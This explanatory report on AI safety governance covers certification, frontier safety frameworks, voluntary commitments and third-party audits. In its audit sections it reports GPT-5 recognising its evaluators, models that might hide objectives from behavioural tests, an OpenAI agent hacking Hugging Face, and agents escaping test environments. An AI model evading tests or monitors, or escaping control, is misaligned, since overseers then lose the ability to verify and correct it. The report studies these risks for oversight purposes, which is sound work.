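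MORSECORP agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. The government could act because the company had promised in its contracts to follow the NIST publication, and because the False Claims Act penalises people who use false statements to obtain federal money. NIST itself cannot fine anyone for ignoring the publication. The Act also gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, as happened here, so employees have a reason to report violations that an outside assessor might never find.

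A private buyer is usually in a weaker position. It can sue for breach of contract, but it generally has to prove that the breach caused a loss, and many software contracts cap damages at about a year's fees. If Tarn let its certificate lapse but its chatbot worked perfectly, the hospital might recover almost nothing. A clause that let the hospital cancel immediately would be more useful.

### The Long-Term Stock Exchange's proposal

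A stock exchange can impose a standard on a whole company, including parts that customers never see. The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) is a small American exchange that tries to attract companies with long-term plans. It announced proposed AI rules in *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, which Traders Magazine published on 1 December 2026. The rules would require an annual independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards.

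LTSE's existing rules are much less strict. SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change to Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019) describes a rule that requires listed companies to develop and publish certain long-term policies. LTSE's *Listing Standards* presents the principles behind these policies as a framework for policies that "reflect who you are", so companies have a lot of freedom over the content. The new proposal would add an outside examiner. Depending on the final wording, a company might still be able to write an undemanding AI policy and have the examiner confirm each year that it complied.

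An exchange's listing rules cover only the companies that list on it. Many more companies have shares that can be traded there, because American exchanges also handle trades in shares listed on other American exchanges. Listing rules would not affect developers without public shares. Anthropic became a public company on 19 November, but LTSE's rules would apply to it only if it chose to list there.

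Such a rule could matter at a company like Anthropic, where shareholders other than the founders have little power to demand an audit. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. An independent trust can appoint most of the directors, so other shareholders who want an audit would have to persuade the trust or the founders.

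An exchange's proposal takes effect only through the procedure of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC publishes the proposal for comment and normally has 45 days after publication to decide, though it can extend the process to 240 days. In 2019 the SEC published LTSE's policy rule within two weeks of receiving it, and later approved it.

SEC approval would turn a private exchange's idea into a rule. LTSE would have to file any later change to the rule, including its removal, with the SEC, and a listed company could not rewrite the requirement for itself. But the SEC would be deciding only whether the rule was consistent with securities law, not whether the examinations made AI safer.

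LTSE's main weakness is that companies don't need it. LTSE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a company can list on another exchange at the same time. Its first two listed companies, Twilio and Asana, kept their New York Stock Exchange listings when they joined in 2021. PolicyRisk's *LTSE Hands Out Freebies to Lure Long-Term Stock Companies* (2026) reports that LTSE may give companies free products and services for up to five years. LTSE can't easily impose expensive audits on companies it has to attract this way.

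The AI proposal could still influence rules elsewhere. In September 2025, LTSE petitioned the SEC to let public companies report earnings twice a year instead of quarterly. The SEC proposed such a rule the following May, according to LTSE (2026). If the SEC or a larger exchange took up the AI proposal in the same way, many more companies would have to comply.

### Comparing the penalties

| Penalty | Who imposes it | What the company loses | Main weakness |
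|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sale | Buyer | Revenue from that customer | A false claim may go unnoticed |
| Lost cover | Insurer | Protection against claims | Matters little to a company that doesn't need insurance |
| Contract damages | Court or arbitrator | Compensation, often capped | The buyer has to prove its loss |
| Delisting | Exchange | Its place on that exchange | The company may be listed elsewhere |

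Losing a sale is probably the most common of these penalties, since a buyer can impose it without going to court or proving that anyone was harmed. It works well against a supplier without a certificate, but does little against one with a misleading certificate unless the buyer checks the certificate's scope and the latest test results.

Losing insurance can hurt a company most after an accident. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the cyber insurance policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack on the company. The manufacturer had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Travelers alleged that it used this only to protect its firewall, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. A supplier that misdescribed an AI agent to get insurance could lose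 its policy in the same way, just as customers began to make claims.

Contract damages usually go only to the buyer. If Tarn's chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, the hospital could sue Tarn for breaching the certification clause. The patient would usually need a different legal basis, such as negligence, because they never signed the contract.

Delisting by the New York Stock Exchange would be a serious threat to most companies, but delisting by LTSE would do little harm to a company with a second listing, because its shares would continue to trade. Exchanges also hesitate to delist companies because shareholders suffer too. The proposed public reports may therefore be a stronger deterrent. Investors can sue a public company over statements that misled them about something important, and an annual report on AI safeguards would give their lawyers specific claims to check.

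## How widely the frameworks are adopted and how well companies keep to them

Buyers, insurers and exchanges can push a company into adopting a standard, but they can't tell from its adoption how the company will behave afterwards. Tarn Systems, the fictional clinic supplier, could hold a genuine certificate under a standard that let it choose its own targets, and then ignore those targets once the auditor left. To judge what a framework achieves, we need to know how many companies adopt it, how much it demands and whether they follow it, because a good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

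### Counting certificates

ISO surveys certificates for its management system standards, and the 2025 edition is the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*. (Global ACI is the accreditation organisation that replaced IAF.) The survey counts only certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025 and came from certifiers whose accreditation bodies have signed Global ACI's recognition arrangement. It is the best place to look for an official total, although it omits unaccredited certificates and any changes in 2026.

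Many of the figures in circulation come from companies with something to sell. In *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), NovelVista, which sells courses for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, puts the number of certified organisations at roughly 350 by the middle of the year. It attributes the figure to unnamed "industry compilations" but warns that the count is unofficial. In October, the technology provider Aventra Group announced its own certificate in a press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), and placed itself among fewer than 400 holders worldwide.

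The two figures may have the same origin, so one may not confirm the other. The companies also have different interests, since a course provider benefits if readers believe the standard is spreading quickly, while a new holder benefits if the certificate is rare. Aventra also claimed that its certificate would let customers "entirely bypass" months of supplier reviews. But customers would still have to check the product itself, because the certificate covers only the process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that even the standard for certification bodies states this limit.

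If NovelVista's estimate of 350 organisations is about right, ISO/IEC 42001 is still much less widely adopted than older standards. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, had 1,611,729 valid certificates at the end of 2025, or about 4,600 for every organisation in that estimate, though it has had decades to spread. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability scheme for applications built on language models, calls the evidence on 42001 adoption thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. Several early holders were large technology suppliers. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* dates Amazon Web Services' certificate to November 2024, Anthropic's to January 2025 and ServiceNow's to December 2025.

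The total also depends on what one counts. The Amazon certificate that Bright Defense describes covered four services, but it counts as one certificate, as does one covering a small company's entire business. Mesopartner explains that some certifiers reported the number of certificates when ISO had asked for the number of sites, until ISO began requesting separate figures in 2018. Totals can also change when certifiers drop out of the survey, as important ones from Britain, Japan, the United States and other countries did in 2019. If the next edition shows twice as many 42001 certificates, the increase could partly reflect a change in which certifiers took part.

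Surveys of intentions suggest much wider adoption than certificate counts do. BSI, which sells audits against the standard, reported that 26% of respondents said their organisation was taking steps to align with it. A company could truthfully say this after buying the text and holding one meeting. If only a few hundred organisations have a certificate, "taking steps" must usually mean less than certification.

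Use of NIST's framework is even harder to measure because it has no certificates to count, so researchers have to ask companies whether they use it. A company might say yes because it tests every system against the framework's outcomes, or because its policy borrows the headings "govern, map, measure and manage". A useful survey would also ask for an example of a decision the framework changed.

Safety frameworks are easier to count because companies publish them and there are so few. METR counted twelve in December 2025.

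### What the twelve frameworks demand

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They did the work at SaferAI, a research organisation, and adapted the criteria from an earlier proposal that drew on aviation, nuclear power and banking. Siméon Campos, that proposal's lead author, also worked on the study, so SaferAI helped to design the criteria it graded companies against. But the researchers published their score, the passages they relied on and their reasoning for each of the 780 pairings of company and criterion, so a company that disagrees can identify exactly where.

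Under the criteria, a developer should first state how much risk it will accept, as both probability and severity. It should then choose measures of danger and protection, and promise to reach a set level of protection if the danger reaches a set level. If it can't provide that protection, it should pause.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer will accept at most a one in 100,000 chance per year that its model helps to kill more than 1,000 people. It might treat the model as dangerous if novices with access to it succeed at a laboratory planning task 20 percentage points more often than novices without it. To reduce the danger, it might use filters that stop 99% of dangerous requests from skilled attackers. The developer would have to explain why those filters keep the risk below one in 100,000. If it did not state the risk it would accept, an outsider could not tell whether 99%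 was strict or lax.

No company came close to meeting all the criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for a young field measured against industries with decades of practice. They therefore also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. It was 54%, three times the median.

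| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. An AI company could adopt a bank's arrangements for an independent risk officer with little change. Yet the median score for having such an officer was zero, against Anthropic's 75%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. By contrast, even the imaginary company scores only 39% on risk analysis, and some of the methods it would need may not exist yet.

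Most of the frameworks also scored near zero on finding risks that nobody has listed in advance. They concentrate on known categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a new kind of danger might not trigger any of their tests. All the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. They typically addressed loss of control over an AI system by describing research they hoped to do instead of protections they would have in place.

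Most of the frameworks leave major steps, such as pausing development, to the company's discretion, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and don't make clear who has the final say. A company that promises to consider a pause can keep its promise by briefly discussing one. Such a framework is very hard to break, so a perfect record of keeping to it doesn't necessarily mean the company has done anything difficult.

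Several companies measure the risk of their models relative to what competitors have already released. This has some logic because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is available elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues warn that companies using this approach could collectively weaken their standards. Suppose two companies each allow a new model to raise a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by up to 5 percentage points over the best model already on the market. If they take turns releasing models at that limit, neither breaks its rule, but after six releases the chance will have risen by 30 points.

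Some commitments had become weaker or less specific between versions without a clear justification. A developer may have good reasons to revise a test, but without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision improved the test or weakened it. People may still disagree when the reasons are published, as they did over Anthropic's long explanation of its February 2026 revision. That revision came two months after the study, so the 34% applies to a version that Anthropic has since replaced.

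The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. Its AI Safety Index covers both what companies publish and what they do, including how they test models, treat whistleblowers and plan for systems more capable than people. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) received a D or D-minus.

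Stelling and colleagues contrast the broad index with their own narrower focus on the frameworks. A broad index is better for comparing companies as a whole, because a developer with a mediocre framework may have excellent security. But a buyer can't tell from a single letter grade whether a company has a weak policy or a good policy that it ignores.

### Sixteen companies and their White House promises

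Researchers can more easily check whether companies keep their promises when those promises are specific and dated. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies.

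The companies promised to:

- have insiders and outsiders try to make their models misbehave
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward people who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated content
- report on their models' abilities and limits
- do research on risks to society
- use AI to address major problems such as climate change

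The White House did not say what would count as keeping these promises, so Wang and colleagues split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven for each commitment. For weight security, for example, they asked whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access to the weights. A company got a yes only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence. The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analyses.

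The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, equivalent to 4. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher, perhaps partly because they had more time to produce evidence. The first signatories had 17 months before the cut-off, while Apple had five.

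Weight security was by far the weakest area, with an average of 17%, or eight yeses out of a possible 48. The eight came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the other eleven companies scored zero.

The eleven companies may have protected their models without disclosing how. A company may have good security reasons for not describing its defences, and only the commitment on public reporting required publication. Some of the eleven also had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues note that the White House asked for the same measures from companies in very different businesses, including some that largely do not develop models. The commitments also covered only future models above a certain level of capability, so a company that built no such models could score zero on some indicators without breaking its commitments.

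Scores can also be too high. One indicator covers whether a company advances AI safety research, and another covers whether it empowers its trust and safety teams. A company with skilled communications staff can produce convincing documents about both, regardless of what its researchers and safety teams can do. Because each indicator is scored zero or one, a modest programme that meets the criterion gets the same score as an outstanding one.

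The 53% is therefore best understood as the share of promises for which companies had published adequate evidence. The share they actually kept could be higher or lower. The result is still poor, because the companies chose to make these promises publicly and most could easily have said more about them.

### Accusations of broken promises

Individual disputes can reveal more about conduct than a score, because the accuser has to point to a particular rule and a particular action.

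Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit, which call for openness about how developers test their models. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, some of them by outside testers. The point about rigorous checks did not address the complaint about when Google published the results, and the Seoul text set no clear deadline for publishing them.

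In February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, Nolan reported. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity capability, the first of its models to receive that rating. The Midas Project argued that under the framework, this rating required safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found that this one could not.

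OpenAI may have sincerely intended that meaning all along, but it wrote the rule, resolved the ambiguity in its own favour, and ran the tests that determined whether the rule applied. The facts about the release were hardly in dispute, but the rule was ambiguous enough that two careful readers could disagree about whether OpenAI had complied.

In Anthropic's case, critics mostly objected that it had changed its rules by dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic defended the change by saying the promise was unworkable for one company alone. The policy allowed Anthropic to amend it, so a strict check of its conduct against the current text would show no breach, but someone who had relied on the old text could still reasonably feel misled. Any measure of adherence therefore has to specify which version of a policy it uses, and should count the promises a company withdrew as well as those it broke.

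*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test of accountability that helps to compare such cases. Outsiders must be able to see what a company did, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. The parliamentarians could see what Google had done and ask for an explanation, but they could not penalise the company through their letter. California's attorney general can sue a developer under SB 53, which gave the complaint about OpenAI more weight than it would have had a year earlier.

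Counting accusations would be a bad way to rank companies. Critics can allege a breach only if a framework makes a definite commitment and the company publishes enough about its models to check it. OpenAI's critics could make their case because OpenAI had published both its framework and the model's rating. A company that promised almost nothing, or kept its test results secret, would probably attract fewer accusations of this kind even if it behaved much worse.

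### Would the companies have done it anyway?

Even perfect information about what companies do would not show how much of it they do because of their commitments. When Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, for example, it already used many of the measures the policy required. A researcher who scored Anthropic a year later would have found high compliance, though the policy might have changed little about what the company did.

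The same problem affects the finding that early signatories of the White House commitments scored higher. Signing early may have led them to do more, but the White House started with the most prominent developers. These had larger safety teams and more experience publishing about their models, so they might have scored well without signing. Rost faces a similar difficulty when rating six ways of governing AI, from the use of risk scores in criminal sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The voluntary commitments cover some of the most capable systems and also have the weakest design, so Rost can't tell which explains their problems.

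One improvement would be to score companies before and after they sign, and to score similar companies that never sign at the same times. Suppose signatories' average rose from 35% to 53% while non-signatories' rose from 25% to 38%. Signatories improved by 18 points, but the others improved by 13 without signing, so the best estimate of the effect of signing would be 5 points. King and Lenox could make this kind of comparison in their study of Responsible Care because they had annual data on both members and non-members.

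The estimate would be reliable only if both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. It would be too low if non-signatories copied the signatories, which is quite likely in an industry where people move between companies and read each other's policies. With only sixteen signatories, one unusual company could change the result. The different signing dates could help a little, because researchers could compare the companies that signed in July 2023 with those that had not yet signed. But eight of the others signed within two months, which leaves little time for a difference to appear.

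The effect of ISO/IEC 42001 would be easier to test because thousands of companies could adopt it. A government that wanted to help small businesses could offer to pay for certification and, if 400 eligible companies applied, choose 200 by lottery so that the two groups would be similar on average at the start. A year later, testers who did not know which companies had won could check the AI products of all 400 for errors, leaks and harmful answers. If the winners' products were no safer, buyers should not treat the certificate as evidence of a safer product, though it might still help companies attract customers.

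There are too few frontier developers for a randomized trial of safety frameworks, and none would let chance decide whether it had a safety policy. But researchers could test whether a framework's text determines what the company must do. They could give ten independent experts the text and a set of invented test results, and ask each whether the company would have to delay a release. If the experts split evenly, the framework does not settle the question, and nobody will be able to establish later whether the company complied. The test needs no confidential information, so researchers could run it before a dispute began.

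Checking conduct directly would require more access. An investigator could draw 60 claims at random from the public statements of many AI companies, such as "we test every model before internal use", and ask to see the records behind each one. If 6 proved false, then probably between about 5% and 20% of all the companies' claims would be false. Wang and colleagues propose a check that is easier to arrange. Six months after making a commitment, a company would publish a report explaining what it did about each part and what it changed because of the commitment. The company would still be describing its own conduct, but its claims would have to be specific enough for employees, regulators or auditors to contradict.

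## How third-party assessment works and where it fails

Professional assessors, like researchers, usually need an AI company's permission to check its claims against its records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. A few saw unreleased models or internal documents, usually under confidential contracts, and developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some developers' reports mentioned outside testers without naming them, so readers couldn't ask those testers what they had found.

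### METR's assessment of GPT-5

One of the better-documented third-party assessments is METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR described in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (August 2025). OpenAI chose to let METR test the model before release, though no regulator had ordered it to. METR doesn't accept payment from developers for such evaluations, but they do give it free model access and compute credits.

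METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing fees, but it still needs developers' goodwill, because a company that dislikes a report can give early access to another assessor next time. Losing access would hurt some assessors more than others. A member of the research group Redwood wrote, in a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, that losing its official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten the group's existence.

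METR considered three ways GPT-5 might contribute to a catastrophe: by greatly speeding up AI research, by copying itself and operating outside anyone's control, or by sabotaging work inside an AI company. The assessment did not cover biological weapons, so its favourable result was not evidence about that risk.

METR had access to the model and its reasoning traces, the text a model writes for itself while working on a problem. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model, but METR could not verify the answers. They mattered because some kinds of training can teach a model to write harmless-looking traces regardless of what it is doing.

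The main test used software tasks that METR had already timed people on. METR estimated that GPT-5 would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a plausible range of about one to four and a half hours. METR judged this too low for any of the three dangers and concluded that a catastrophe was unlikely. It also found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and correctly identified METR as the tester. A model that can do this might behave better in tests than in use.

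METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this and said it had not needed such approval for any other report on its website. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed the conclusion, but readers can't rule it out, and a less scrupulous assessor might not have disclosed the arrangement.

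After assessing GPT-5, METR could not require OpenAI to fix anything or return for another test. Brundage and colleagues found that this was normal. Assessments were done once, and companies often updated their systems without letting assessors look again. Later models can do much longer tasks than GPT-5, so METR's finding can't be assumed to hold for them.

Some outside work is even further from an audit. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, companies also use third parties to supplement their own staff, for example in specialised fields or during busy periods of testing. These outsiders design tests for the company more than they check its claims. If they work under the developer's control, the assessment is first-party, even if a press release makes it sound independent.

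### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an assessment need to know how much the auditor could have missed. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The levels depend partly on what the auditor can see. With black-box access, an auditor sends a model requests and reads its answers. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access reveals all of them, including the weights.

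| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could detect | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents, the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, practice that departs from policy | Early to mid-2026 |
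| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of hardware, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates are the forecasts Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026. Those for the two highest levels assumed large investments soon.

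The levels differ most in how much the auditor relies on the company. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks whether managers followed the release procedure, and confirms that the model under test is the one customers use. At AAL-3 the auditor can look anywhere, but a very suspicious outsider might still worry that the company had tampered with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is meant to address that worry too, and it borrows from the methods used to verify arms control treaties. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to trust each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

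*Frontier AI Auditing* places the best current practice at AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1). It counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at that level, and METR's work on GPT-5 roughly fits the description too. The paper acknowledges that engagements this limited would not qualify as audits in some other fields. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and calls for the leading developers to move up to AAL-2 soon.

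A shortage of qualified auditors, and of secure ways to show them a company's secrets, is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even $1 million would be a small expense for a large frontier developer.

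Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work if audits became normal. This is a reason for caution about the paper's recommendations on how much auditing the industry needs. The scale itself is less open to that objection because it lists what an auditor would miss at every level, and most sellers of certificates tell their customers less than that.

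### Accurate findings about the wrong thing

An auditor can describe a model correctly and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues give four ways this can happen.

The auditor may examine the company's best-behaved system and overlook a riskier one. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 did so during an internal test, so an audit limited to products on sale would not have covered it. The company may also change the system after the audit, and a new tool or a weaker filter can make the system more dangerous even if the model stays the same.

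A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat window but carry out the same task in small steps as an agent. The public product may also have excellent security while the servers that store the weights do not, and a thief who copies the weights doesn't have to get past the product's filters.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because of these problems. But a wider scope makes audits slower, more expensive and more dependent on staff interviews and internal records, which a company can prepare in advance. A narrow audit with a clearly stated scope may be more useful to a buyer who needs to know about a single product.

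### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have a private firm audit their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes how the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator.

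Their sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors. Under the new rules:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee
- engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a few weeks
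- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but independent checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors invented them to let plants pass.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so it is unlikely that the experiment simply attracted more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants normally differ). The average reduction was modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report.

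The researchers changed several rules at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved less if nobody had repeated the readings.

The same incentive problem applies to AI. A Gujarati plant didn't need to tie its auditor's fee to a favourable result, because it could replace the auditor with a more lenient one the following year. AI developers that choose their own assessors can do the same, so banning result-dependent fees leaves much of the problem in place. A fund that all developers paid into would deal with it more directly. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from a source other than the audited company at AAL-3 and above, and want urgent work on alternatives for the lower levels.

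The remedy used in Gujarat would be harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant and an accepted way to measure it, so an engineer could return to the same chimney and see whether the auditor had lied. Two honest AI assessors may get different results because they wrote different prompts or spent different amounts of time. Re-checks would work best for fixed tests on a stored copy of the model.

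Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a pool of firms able to audit any of them. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and an expert on cyberattacks can't replace one on biological weapons. A lottery among three qualified firms would still be better than letting the developer pick, but the firms would soon know all their possible clients and might hope for consultancy work or jobs from them. Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that broke the law. More truthful reports on AI models would change companies' conduct less if nobody acted on them.

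### What tests of behaviour can't establish

Even an honest assessor with plenty of access might not be able to verify some claims that governments care about. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes this argument about claims that something is absent, such as "this model has no hidden objectives".

If a model that wants to escape its developer's control recognises every test and behaves well during it, its answers will match those of a model with no such aim. An assessor can't tell the two apart from those answers, and more tests of the same kind won't help. GPT-5's ability to recognise METR's tests shows that this kind of recognition is realistic, although METR did not conclude that the model was concealing an aim to escape control.

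Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability, because a single success is enough, and that it can measure bias or resistance to particular attacks. They criticise laws and policies for treating the same evidence as proof of much stronger claims. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other texts, and concluded that many presuppose evidence that independent assessors can't currently obtain.

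When California replaced an earlier bill with SB 53, it dropped the requirement for a third party to judge safety. SB 53 still allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to examine the model's internal activity. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple program that learns to recognise patterns in that activity, such as those that accompany deception. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

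Even a probe that catches 97% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags only 1% of honest ones may not be enough when deception is rare. If 100 of a model's 100,000 responses were deceptive, the probe would flag 97 of them and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be genuine. An assessor would still have to investigate each alarm by other means.

Seth and Sankarapu therefore want assessors to supplement probes by switching off parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and by comparing the model before and after safety training. Assessors would run these tests on secure hardware, judge the results against thresholds set in advance, and publish failures as well as successes. They think probes and small-scale versions of the switching-off test are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but the full set of tests is still out of reach for the largest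 models. They concede that a company might train a model to satisfy the probes. If the method fails, they want governments to stop asking for claims that nobody can verify.

Decisions about safety rarely need proof that a model has no hidden objective, and passing a test can still lower the estimated probability of one. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% estimate that a model has a hidden objective, and the tests would expose 70% of such models and never flag a model without one. If the model passes, the estimate falls to about 3%. If the tests would expose only 5% of such models, because the rest detect that they are being tested, it falls only to 9.5%.

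The value of a pass thus depends on how often the tests catch a model that is hiding something. Researchers can try to measure this by training a hidden objective into a model and asking other teams to find it. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind contest in which teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to its training data. The main uncertainty is whether a planted objective is as hard to find as one that develops by accident.

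A developer can also limit the damage a model could do if it had a hidden objective, for instance by monitoring its actions and denying it access to important systems. Seth and Sankarapu object that these controls reduce the risk only while they work, whereas many laws concern the model itself. That is a fair reading of some laws, but people outside the company care about the harm, whatever its cause. The stronger objection is that controls fail in practice, as they did when agents got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026.

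Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their minds if, for example, evaluators were routinely catching hidden objectives before release within two or three years, without looking inside the models.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that will require frontier developers to have an outside audit every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such audits had previously been voluntary in the United States. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires developers to have their compliance audited.

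The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets several conditions for the audit. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its public documents, but may insist that the auditor read them on its premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

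Illinois' frontier AI law carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce these penalties.

The audit examines whether the developer published a safety framework and followed it, as the act requires. As in California, the developer writes the framework, so an auditor could confirm that a developer had fully complied with an undemanding one. The auditor also has to assess the developer's internal controls, and this should expose a safety team with no real authority. But the audit clause mentions only "materials", so a developer might argue that the auditor has no right to test its models.

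The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system, and the clause doesn't require the auditor to be licensed. The attorney general receives a redacted report. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and suggests they review the role of legal privilege in the process. A company that follows this advice may be careful about what it puts in writing for the auditor.

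### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. The first, SB 813, expressly says that no developer has to undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

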